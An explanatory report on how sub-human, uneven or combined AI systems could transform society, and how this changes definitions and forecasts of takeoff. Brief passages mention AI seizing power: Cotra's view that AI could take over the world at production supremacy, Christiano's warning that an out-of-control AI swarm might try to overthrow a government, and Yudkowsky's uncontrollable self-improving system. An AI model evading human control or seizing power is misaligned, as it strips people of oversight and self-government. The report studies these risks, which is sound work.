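# Transformative AI without human-level AI, and what it means for takeoff

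## What counts as transformative, narrow, sub-human and takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that affects society about as much as a major technological revolution. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. AI might not need to match people at everything before it transforms society. But people commonly treat the two as one event, in which the world carries on much as before until a machine can do everything a person can, and then everything changes.

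AI might be transformative without being human-level in at least three ways. A specialised (or narrow) system, one that performs well in a single field or on a single kind of task, could be enough if the field matters enough. An uneven (usually called "jagged") general system could work across many fields, well above skilled people in some abilities and below them in others. Or several AI systems, or several copies of one, could combine into a system that does what none of them does alone. Each individual system in these cases would be sub-human, meaning clearly below skilled people in some of the abilities it would need to replace them across the board, however good it is at the rest.

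"Takeoff" is the period in which AI moves from one level of capability or influence to a much higher one. Some well-known forecasts place the start of takeoff at human-level AI, which is too late if weaker systems transform the world first.

### AI defined by its effects

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written as background to the funder Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. He wanted to classify AI by its impact and avoid disputes that don't affect that impact, such as whether a machine could have emotions. His short definition of transformative AI is AI that sets off a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

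That leaves a lot to judgement, so he added a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

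Only the second is close to human-level AI. One of Karnofsky's illustrations is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Another speeds up a few very important areas of science but is limited everywhere else. He included such cases partly because they affected his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. The forecast depends less on anyone reproducing most of what a human brain does if there are more paths to transformative AI.

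Neither of Karnofsky's definitions strictly implies the other, as he acknowledges. The short one is about AI's effect on the world, while the longer one is mostly about what AI systems can do. A laboratory could in principle build a system that meets the longer definition, and the world might still change very little for years.

Other people soon used "transformative" for much smaller changes. Open Philanthropy later published a note specifically to stress how large a change it meant, in contrast to looser talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed three levels instead. All three levels involve practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and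 resources. The levels differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

*Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give mass surveillance and swarms of armed drones as examples. They thought wider use of existing AI might be enough to cause such a change. *Transformative AI*, their middle level, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and would probably show up as a widespread rise in productivity. They suggested that language interfaces could do this. *Radically transformative AI* could shift the long-run measures of human welfare. In their view, only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done so.

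These names are easy to confuse, because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top level, not the middle one. The glossary of AISafety.info, an introductory site, uses Karnofsky's scale. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" without a qualifier in Karnofsky's sense.

The historical analogues cast doubt on the idea that one specialised system could reach the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that there is no clear evidence of any single technology causing change on that scale alone; clusters of technologies seem to have done it. They respond that AI is itself a method for producing such a cluster. They think radical change could come from many separate AI services that collectively perform most economically relevant tasks, without fully human-level intelligence. They do not assess how likely this is, so their paper establishes little more than that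 the category makes sense.

### Generality and performance

The term "human-level" conflates how well a system does a task with how many tasks it can do. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates the two as performance and generality. Performance is the depth of a system's ability, measured against adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, the comparison is with literate English speakers. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given depth. The table below shortens the paper's table and keeps its examples from September 2023.

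| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
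| Superhuman: better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The right-hand column is now out of date, and people disagree about what should replace it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to reject commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"). She also asked for clearer milestones. The two axes are still useful regardless of how that disagreement is resolved.

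Specialised systems belong in the left-hand column, and some have been superhuman for years. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the structures of proteins better than any person can, and does nothing else. Uneven general systems belong in the right-hand column, but their row can badly understate their best abilities, because Morris and colleagues rate a system by the minimum it achieves over *most* tasks. In 2023 the leading language models were already Competent at short essays and simple programming, but they were rated Emerging because that was their level at most other tasks. By the same rule, a model could outdo every living chemist at chemistry and still be rated an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues recognise this danger, and mention that a system might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. A low rating in the right-hand column is therefore weak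 evidence that a system's effects will be small.

The table has no separate place for combined systems. Each part could sit on the left while the whole system does the work of something on the right. (The original table's "No AI" row, omitted above, does contain one general combined system, Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that splits work among many people.) A group of limited systems might transform the world while still falling short of people in important ways as a group, or the group might amount to human-level AI although no member does. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on the speed of takeoff explicitly allows the second possibility. His AGI could be one capable system or "many narrow AIs working together", and he thinks his model fits the latter better.

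### Takeoff from where to where

A takeoff speed is the time between two thresholds, so it means nothing unless both are stated, and people often don't state them. Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) after he asked people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant and found that their answers often weren't what he had assumed.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, an intellect far beyond people in virtually every field. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Any effects that sub-human systems have on the world come before the period he measures.

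*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) dropped human-level AI from the definition. It calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Even slow takeoff involves rapid growth. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, whereas at 3% the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expects slow takeoff because a slightly worse AGI is easier to build than AGI itself, so someone will build it first, and it would already transform the world radically. Barnett adds a third possibility that the test does not cover well, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

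Davidson uses a different starting point for takeoff but keeps human-level AI as the end point. His takeoff runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but 5% could reflect one isolated success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% AI might already be close to transformative. He estimates that 20% corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since labour earns about half of a world output of about $100 trillion. He chose this interval because he thinks the bigger disagreement about speed is over how quickly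 AI will go from sub-human but hugely influential to human-level. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years.

Bostrom thus starts measuring takeoff roughly where Davidson stops. Someone who expects ten years of upheaval from sub-human systems, followed by a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within a week, expects a fast takeoff by Bostrom's definition and quite a slow one by Davidson's.

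People also confuse the speed of takeoff with the separate question of who pulls ahead. In the scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky called "foom", a single system rapidly improves until the rest of the world cannot control it. Barnett contrasts this with the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that one project would outstrip everyone else. Hanson's position is therefore often called slow takeoff, even though he argues that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

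### What AI can do and what it changes

Bostrom defines takeoff by what AI systems can do (capability takeoff), while Christiano defines it by what they change in the world (impact takeoff). Either can be fast while the other is slow. Davidson considered measuring takeoff by economic growth but rejected this because capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delay the effect on output or keep it small. Bottlenecks are tasks that AI cannot yet do and that limit the whole process. His "readily automate" criterion is a compromise because it accounts for profit and the cost of adapting but does not require anyone to have deployed the AI.

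Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go much further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no capability threshold has particular significance, that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term economic transformation is uncertain. If they are right, an early capability takeoff would be little help in predicting when the impact comes. Their view counts equally against treating human-level AI as the decisive moment and against inferring rapid change from impressive sub-human systems.

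The gap can also make steady technical progress look like an explosion. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but remains a minor part of the economy until it is nearly transformative, at which point total output shoots up. A reply under the same post suggests a simple model for checking this. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. Holding human output at 1 and starting with AI at about 1% of it gives:

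| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

AI output grows at a constant rate throughout the table, yet growth in total output rises from an ordinary rate to a doubling within a year. Over the first four years, total output rises by a factor of 1.98. Any ordinary growth in human output would push that past 2, so this is just about a slow takeoff by Christiano's test. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the economy grows by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is fast. The model is crude, since it assumes perfect substitution and so rules out bottlenecks, but it shows that a takeoff can be fast even when AI output grows as smoothly as it does in a slow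 one.

### Discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump well above the past trend of some chosen measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate would have produced the same improvement. For example, ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. The table above contains no discontinuity, because each year's AI output exactly follows the trend of previous years. Growth can still be dangerously fast without a discontinuity. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski safely.

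The definition depends on what is measured and which past trend is extrapolated. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity in explosive power per unit of mass but, as AI Impacts notes, not obviously in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts also excludes the trivial case in which a count goes from zero to one because somebody has made the first example of something. Technological progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have failed to predict the industrial revolution, as Barnett points out.

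In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Ben Garfinkel draws a related distinction between AGI emerging suddenly and AGI having explosive effects once it exists. AGI could arrive in small steps and still have explosive effects, though people tend to assume that sudden emergence and explosive effects go together.

One argument for a jump depends directly on uneven ability. To replace a person outright, a system needs a minimum level of every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its strongest may be far beyond human. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to be allowed everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when the cars became common. AI Impacts replies that a new technology rarely has to replace people all at once. Drivers already use computers to navigate,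 so navigation will not suddenly improve when computers take over the driving. Where people can use a sub-human system alongside their own skills, much of its benefit arrives early and the later jump is smaller. AI Impacts concedes that this reply does not work for every skill. If a computer reacts very quickly but cannot drive safely, a human driver cannot make use of its speed.

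## Measuring takeoff without a human-level threshold

People usually ask when AI will reach human level because they want to know when it will speed up its own development, when it could seize power, or when it will transform the economy. Human-level AI might well be enough for each of these, but it may not be necessary for any of them. This distinction mattered little when all the thresholds seemed decades away, because the gaps between them were small by comparison. It matters much more if some of them are only a few years away.

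A machine can beat the best human players at a game without matching them in every skill. The first chess programs to do so probably had worse intuition about a position than the grandmasters they beat, but they searched so many moves ahead that this didn't matter. Go programs that could beat the best professionals had a blind spot about large loops of stones, and intermediate players who knew about it could exploit it to win. Anyone listing the skills needed to beat a Go champion would surely have included noticing that your stones are being surrounded, yet the programs could beat champions without it.

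Something similar might happen in research. Good scientists have taste, meaning a sense of which directions are worth pursuing. A system with poor taste could perhaps make up for it by trying every promising direction and keeping whatever works. But a chess program needs almost no time or money to test a move, whereas experiments take both. The board games therefore show only that this kind of substitution is possible.

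Human level may not be enough either. A machine that matched one researcher, at the same speed and cost, would help about as much as hiring one more researcher. Any dramatic acceleration would have to come from ways in which AI already exceeds people, such as its breadth of knowledge or how cheaply anyone can copy it.

### What is left of the term

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2026 that "AGI" has stopped being a useful term because AI has got too close to it. She describes the concept as a fuzzy cloud of related definitions. The vagueness was harmless when AGI was far off, since everyone knew roughly what kind of AI the word referred to. If AI had then progressed evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, it would have met most of the definitions at about the same time. Because progress is uneven, AI meets them at different times. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived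 in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it at least a decade away.

Toner advises anyone predicting a sudden change to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. AI that no longer needs people to supply its chips and energy could operate without humans. These milestones might arrive years apart, and a forecast of "AGI" doesn't distinguish between them.

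The post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* lists other ways the phrase misleads. The phrase encourages people to dismiss a system because it lacks an irrelevant skill, such as inventing salsa recipes, or because it loses to the best human players, although no single person is the best at everything. It can also suggest that the danger begins when machines become conscious.

A commenter under that post defends the phrase "human-level AI" for hypothetical discussion of systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people in broad ability, but admits that such systems may never exist. The phrase is also practical, because people already understand it fairly well and a list of separate thresholds takes much longer to explain. That seems a good reason to use it in conversation but not in a forecast, where two people can agree on a date and mean different events.

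Measuring human-level performance precisely doesn't entirely solve the problem. OpenAI built a test called GDPval from realistic tasks in a wide range of American jobs, with help from hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on the test shortly after its release, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Evidently, GPT-5.2 could match experts on the test's tasks without matching them at their jobs.

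Some forecasters have already switched to separate milestones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, for example, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks.

### Measuring how uneven a system is

One alternative to a single human-level threshold is to measure a system's whole profile of strengths and weaknesses. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a way to do this in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Morris also led the paper on levels of AGI.

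Their method scores a system on each task by how far it is from the human average, in units of the human standard deviation (the typical spread between people). If the system scores *x* on a task where people average μ with a standard deviation of σ, then its normalised score is

z = (x − μ) / σ

Each normalised score is capped at a limit in both directions, such as 3 and −3, to keep one extreme result from outweighing the rest. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these capped scores across all the tasks. It is 0 if the system's lead over people, or its lag behind them, is the same on every task.

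Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two Google models and two tests, AIME 2025 for mathematics and ARC-AGI-1 for visual reasoning:

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less uneven because it improved more at the weaker one. But with only two tasks, the index is half the gap between them, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method, so they aren't evidence that AI in general is becoming less uneven.

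The index is a limited guide to transformation. A system that is equally bad at every task gets a perfect 0, so the index means little without the average score. Clipping the scores also hides the size of the most extreme strengths, which are the most likely to let a specialised system change the world. The baseline is still human performance. Making many comparisons with people is better than making one, but it doesn't show which differences matter, so that has to be settled by the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues consider lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills, and the tasks for which people actually use AI, though they point out that the last of these will lag behind events.

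Their hypotheses about unevenness, which they haven't tested, are more directly relevant to takeoff. They suggest that a very uneven system is more likely to work alongside people, who fill in for its weaknesses. A smoother system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people for the same quality of work, and then replace them quickly and wholesale. If so, uneven AI would lead to a more gradual impact takeoff than smooth AI with the same average ability.

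Morris and colleagues also think that highly uneven systems could transform society long before AI reaches a high level across all skills. But they want to track the minimum level across skills, or "floor", because they doubt that a system that is brilliant at mathematics but has almost no memory or ability to plan would have much effect. On this view, a sub-human system can be transformative unless it is too far below people in the skills it needs to use its strengths.

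### Output with and without people

Ajeya Cotra asks what would happen to output if the people left, rather than using a list of skills. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she defines three milestones that apply to any sector of the economy.

Farming shows how far most sectors are from the first of them. If people gave up their machines and farmed like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. If people stopped farming and left the machines behind, yields would fall by 100%, because no tractor plants a field by itself. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

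At what Cotra calls *adequacy*, AI can just barely keep a sector going without people. Output would still collapse if the people left, but not to zero. At *parity*, as she defines it in the full post on Planned Obsolescence, losing the AI would slow the sector more than losing all the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output.

In symbols, let B be the output of people and AI together, P the output of people alone, and A the output of AI alone. Losing the AI costs B − P and losing the people costs B − A, so parity reduces to a comparison between A and P:

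| Milestone | Condition | If the people left |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | Output would collapse but not stop |
| Parity | A > P | Output would fall by less than if the AI left |
| Supremacy | A > B | Output would rise |

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person working with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting every move their own program suggests, but the person contributes nothing. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave the person out.

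None of the three conditions depends on whether the AI resembles a person or how it does the work. Cotra expects people to remain better at many important subtasks at parity, and forcing AI to take those over would cause a substantial loss. A sub-human system could reach parity if its strengths in a sector outweigh its weaknesses there. Supremacy is much harder to reach, because any remaining human advantage must be too small to justify the cost of keeping people involved.

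### The six milestones and their dates

Cotra applies the three conditions to two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest, AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production means everything physical needed to make and run AI, including chip factories, the machines inside them, and power plants.

In April 2026 she thought that AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there. If AI agents replaced everyone in the field, she expected them to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She wasn't sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over some years. Her rough guesses were:

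- research adequacy within the next couple of years;
- research parity about a couple of years after that;
- research supremacy within another year.

She expects the last gap to be short because parity would be like having millions of AI researchers where there are now thousands, which would greatly accelerate progress. She expects the resulting systems to learn new skills from far less data than current AI needs, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors. Reaching the three separate milestones for AI production would then mainly require deploying enough AI and building enough machines for it to control. She thinks that by production supremacy, people would be worse than useless in almost any physical contest with a measurable outcome, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

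These are guesses, and they depend heavily on the step from research to production. That step assumes that better research produces AI that learns physical work quickly. If mining and chip-making still require slow practice in the real world, research supremacy could come long before production adequacy.

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had already forecast a milestone close to production adequacy. She defined a *self-sufficient AI population* as a set of AI systems, with the necessary chips, robots and power, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought one might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI that could run a power station in principle doesn't count if people still run all the power stations and the AI couldn't replace them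 in time. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she called self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone and suggested weaker versions that might matter more for policy, such as ones based on how many people a given AI population would need to sustain it.

Her research dates may already be too late. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) discusses an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the year to October 2026 as over the previous year, and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra estimates, very uncertainly, that this requires AI to make researchers' labour about ten times as productive. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

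But a tenfold gain in productivity is compatible with A = 0. Farm machinery, for example, multiplies yields by more than ten but has not reached adequacy. The METR finding is evidence about how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, but all three milestones also depend on how fast AI would be without Anthropic's staff. If losing the AI would roughly halve the pace of progress, AI alone would have to sustain more than about half the current pace to reach parity.

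Nobody is likely to run that experiment at the right moment. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research to AI that was only just adequate, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Her definitions clarify what people disagree about, but the answer would still be hard to observe.

### One curve, several takeoffs

The choice of milestones can change the length of a takeoff even if everyone agrees on the underlying progress. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, and the ratio of tasks it can do to tasks it can't doubles every year. The ratio starts at 20 to 80, or 0.25. It reaches 0.5 after a year, when AI can do 33% of tasks, and 1 after two years, when it can do 50%. The share of tasks AI can do rises smoothly and levels off as it approaches 100%.

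Here are some takeoffs that people might measure on this one curve:

| Start | End | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of tasks | 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 90% | 5.2 |
| 20% | 99% | 8.6 |
| 5% | 99% | 10.9 |
| 90% | 99% | 3.5 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 3.3 |

If takeoff ends only when AI can do *all* tasks, it has no finite length here, because the curve never reaches 100%. Real progress needn't follow this curve, but the choice of end point matters whenever the last few tasks are hard. The book excerpt *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, published by Obsolete, makes the same point about jobs: automating 99.9% of a process can be vastly different from automating all of it. Autonomous vehicles, for example, still need people to assist them.

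Takeoff can last years longer if its end point is when AI does the work rather than when it becomes able to. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap" between that point and when AI does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Someone could share all his views on AI's abilities and still expect a much longer or shorter impact takeoff.

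### Smooth skills and sudden success

A threshold can also create a jump where the underlying progress has none. Suppose a job needs ten skills, AI succeeds at each with probability *p*, the successes are independent, and one failure ruins the job. The AI then completes the job with probability p¹⁰:

| Success at each skill | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
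| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

An AI that succeeds at each skill 80% of the time looks competent when the skills are tested separately, but it fails about 90% of the time at a job that requires all of them. If its success rate on each skill rises to 99%, it usually succeeds at the job.

Now suppose the failure rate at each skill halves every year, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. Success at the whole job rises by only 0.6 percentage points in the first year and by about 10 points in the second. The second year's gain is almost 17 times the first year's, even though the failure rate at each skill halved in both years. Researchers have had a similar dispute about real language models. Morris et al. recount that Wei et al. described abilities that emerged unpredictably in larger models, and that Schaeffer et al. replied that non-linear scoring had created the effect.

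Whether such a jump matters depends on whether the job is also all-or-nothing in practice. If a person can repair the failed steps, an AI with a success rate of 0.90 at each skill needs about one repair per job, so it is already useful, as navigation computers are to drivers. If no person can step in, the AI's usefulness jumps too. Adequacy is a threshold of this second kind because it requires AI to keep a whole sector running without human intervention. AI could look like a steadily improving assistant for years and then, over a fairly short period, become able to work alone.

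The example exaggerates in some ways. If the AI notices its failures and can retry each failed step once, a success rate of 0.80 becomes 0.96, and success at the job rises from 11% to 66%. The curve is also less steep if failures tend to occur together, because the ten skills then behave more like one.

An AI with uneven abilities completes fewer jobs at first, then improves more suddenly when its weakest skill is fixed. If a job requires ten skills, and an AI succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them and 50% of the time at the tenth, it completes the job 46% of the time. Raising the tenth skill to 99% brings that figure to 90%. This is a reason to track the weakest necessary skill as well as the average, though the Go programs' blind spot shows that a skill can look necessary when it isn't.

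### If impact waits for diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these thresholds still depend too much on what AI can do. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had worked, and its use had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Companies need to build useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and governments need to adapt laws. For similar reasons, electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread.

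Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since divided the process into stages. *What will be left for us to work on?* uses software engineering as its example: models improve, companies turn them into coding agents, early users learn which ways of working are reliable, and then the organisation of the work changes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds a specific reason for slowness: AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but it will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks.

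They also distinguish capability from power. Capability is how well a system solves a given task, while power is what its environment lets it change. For example, AI can't outperform a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. This also complicates Cotra's milestones, since how much AI could produce without people depends partly on what people had let it control beforehand.

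Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect, but they expect those effects to be gradual. They concede that they could be wrong about AI's ability to improve itself, and that a self-improvement feedback loop might cause some discontinuities in impact. They think either AGI or that loop could exist without the other.

The main disagreement with Cotra is over whether the AI industry will behave like the rest of the economy. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. AI companies already try to automate their own research, and they could buy or build slower parts of the supply chain. That seems a good reply for research, where the company that invents the AI is also its first customer, but it is weaker for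 mines and power stations. Slow diffusion in hospitals and law firms is therefore weak evidence about research parity and somewhat better evidence about production parity. Tasks that AI still can't do might limit both.

### If the decisive events come before growth

Defining takeoff by economic output, as Christiano did in 2018, avoids arguments about capability. But output could rise too late for the measure to be useful. If the concern is losing control of AI, what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome. The abilities that bring it about could differ from those that make the economy grow, and could work faster. Accelerating the world economy means designing products, building factories and replacing existing businesses. Winning a political struggle or a war may take much less. A single, very expensive system might also be enough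 to win, while automating millions of jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers.

European colonialism is a rough precedent for a large shift in power that shows up in world output only much later. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still close to its old trend. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. We can't infer from this how likely AI is to follow the same order, and the conquests took far longer than the few years at issue in most AI forecasts.

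The mismatch can go in either direction. Suppose companies need several years to deploy each new AI system. Society might have plenty of warning from visible research progress and small accidents, then see growth jump from 3% to 300% a year when years of inventions are deployed at once. This would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. Or a government might suddenly build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system could outmanoeuvre its opponents but be too expensive to change the economy much, so this might count as a slow takeoff under the same test.

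In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures from November, Christiano (2026) says that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. World output could hardly have doubled over four years by then, so output growth would not show a takeoff by his 2018 definition, even if the event turned out to be decisive.

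One response is to define slow takeoff by the conditions that would help people cope: small failures come before catastrophic ones, many people take the risk seriously, and several AI systems and developers share the lead. These conditions are more closely tied to safety than output is, but they are much harder to measure. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether takeoff had been slow.

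## Theories of how limited systems could combine into general capability

Milestones such as research parity apply to all the AI in a sector taken together, so many limited systems could reach one jointly without anybody building a single system that can do everything. At least three worked-out theories describe how this might happen. Two are verbal arguments and one is a mathematical model with made-up numbers, so none is evidence that it will happen, but they show what would have to be true for it to happen.

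### Services that build other services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In this model, a service is a task that a system performs for a client, who may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

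A large collection of such services doesn't obviously amount to general intelligence, because people keep coming up with new tasks. Drexler answers that general intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. People have this ability because they can learn, and the AI industry has it because it does research and development. Developers work out what a client wants, choose components, and then train, test and upgrade a system. If AI services could do each of these steps, the industry could produce a system for any task on request, although no system within it would be general. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) describes comprehensiveness, the "C" in CAIS, as filling the role that generality, the "G", has in AGI.

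His argument that AI could automate AI research is short:

- Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
- Any part of AI research that AI can't yet do is a human task.
- So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the opening premise, which Drexler introduces as a hypothesis. Anyone who doubts that AI could acquire good research taste can reject it. The argument does establish that a general agent isn't needed. Designing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for a better network architecture and designing a chip are fairly separate jobs, and a system can do one without being able to do the others. In 2019 programs were already searching for better architectures and training algorithms. People still had to define the range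 of possibilities to search, and Drexler expected both this and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

The same feedback loop drives Yudkowsky's "foom", but here it runs through a whole industry instead of one self-modifying system. Drexler thinks the industry would automate AI research piece by piece before anyone could build a self-improving agent, because the agent would need all the same skills plus the autonomy to use them, and combining them in one system wouldn't make any of them simpler. By the time the agent could be built, he argues, services would already be doing everything people might have wanted it for, which leaves little reason to build it.

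### Would a single system do better?

Richard Ngo disagreed with much of Drexler's account, but in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he finds it plausible that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as they do. If the same thing happened in most professions, society could change massively while AI was still quite limited.

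Ngo objects that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass this on to a service for writing essays. Ngo allows that a capable system might have parts, but he denies that parts whose roles people have specified, or can even understand, will compete with parts that a system learns for itself.

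People also use much the same abilities for different tasks, such as writing an essay, planning a holiday and running a meeting. If many AI services need those abilities too, it is probably cheaper to build them once, in one system. If that system could also learn new tasks quickly, without retraining, it would closely resemble AGI, which the separate services were supposed to make unnecessary.

Drexler thinks the advantages of specialisation come from the structure of knowledge, so they would apply to AI as well as to people. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, and merging the two jobs gains almost nothing. A single system that did both would have to reproduce the division internally, where nobody could see it. He cites a translation system from 2017 that contained thousands of small networks called "experts". A controlling component sent each fragment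 of a sentence to a few experts, which came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training.

This example supports Ngo about as much as it supports Drexler. It shows that dividing the labour can help even in a task that looks indivisible. But nobody assigned the experts their specialities, which were rather peculiar, so the experts weren't services in the sense of performing bounded tasks that people had chosen.

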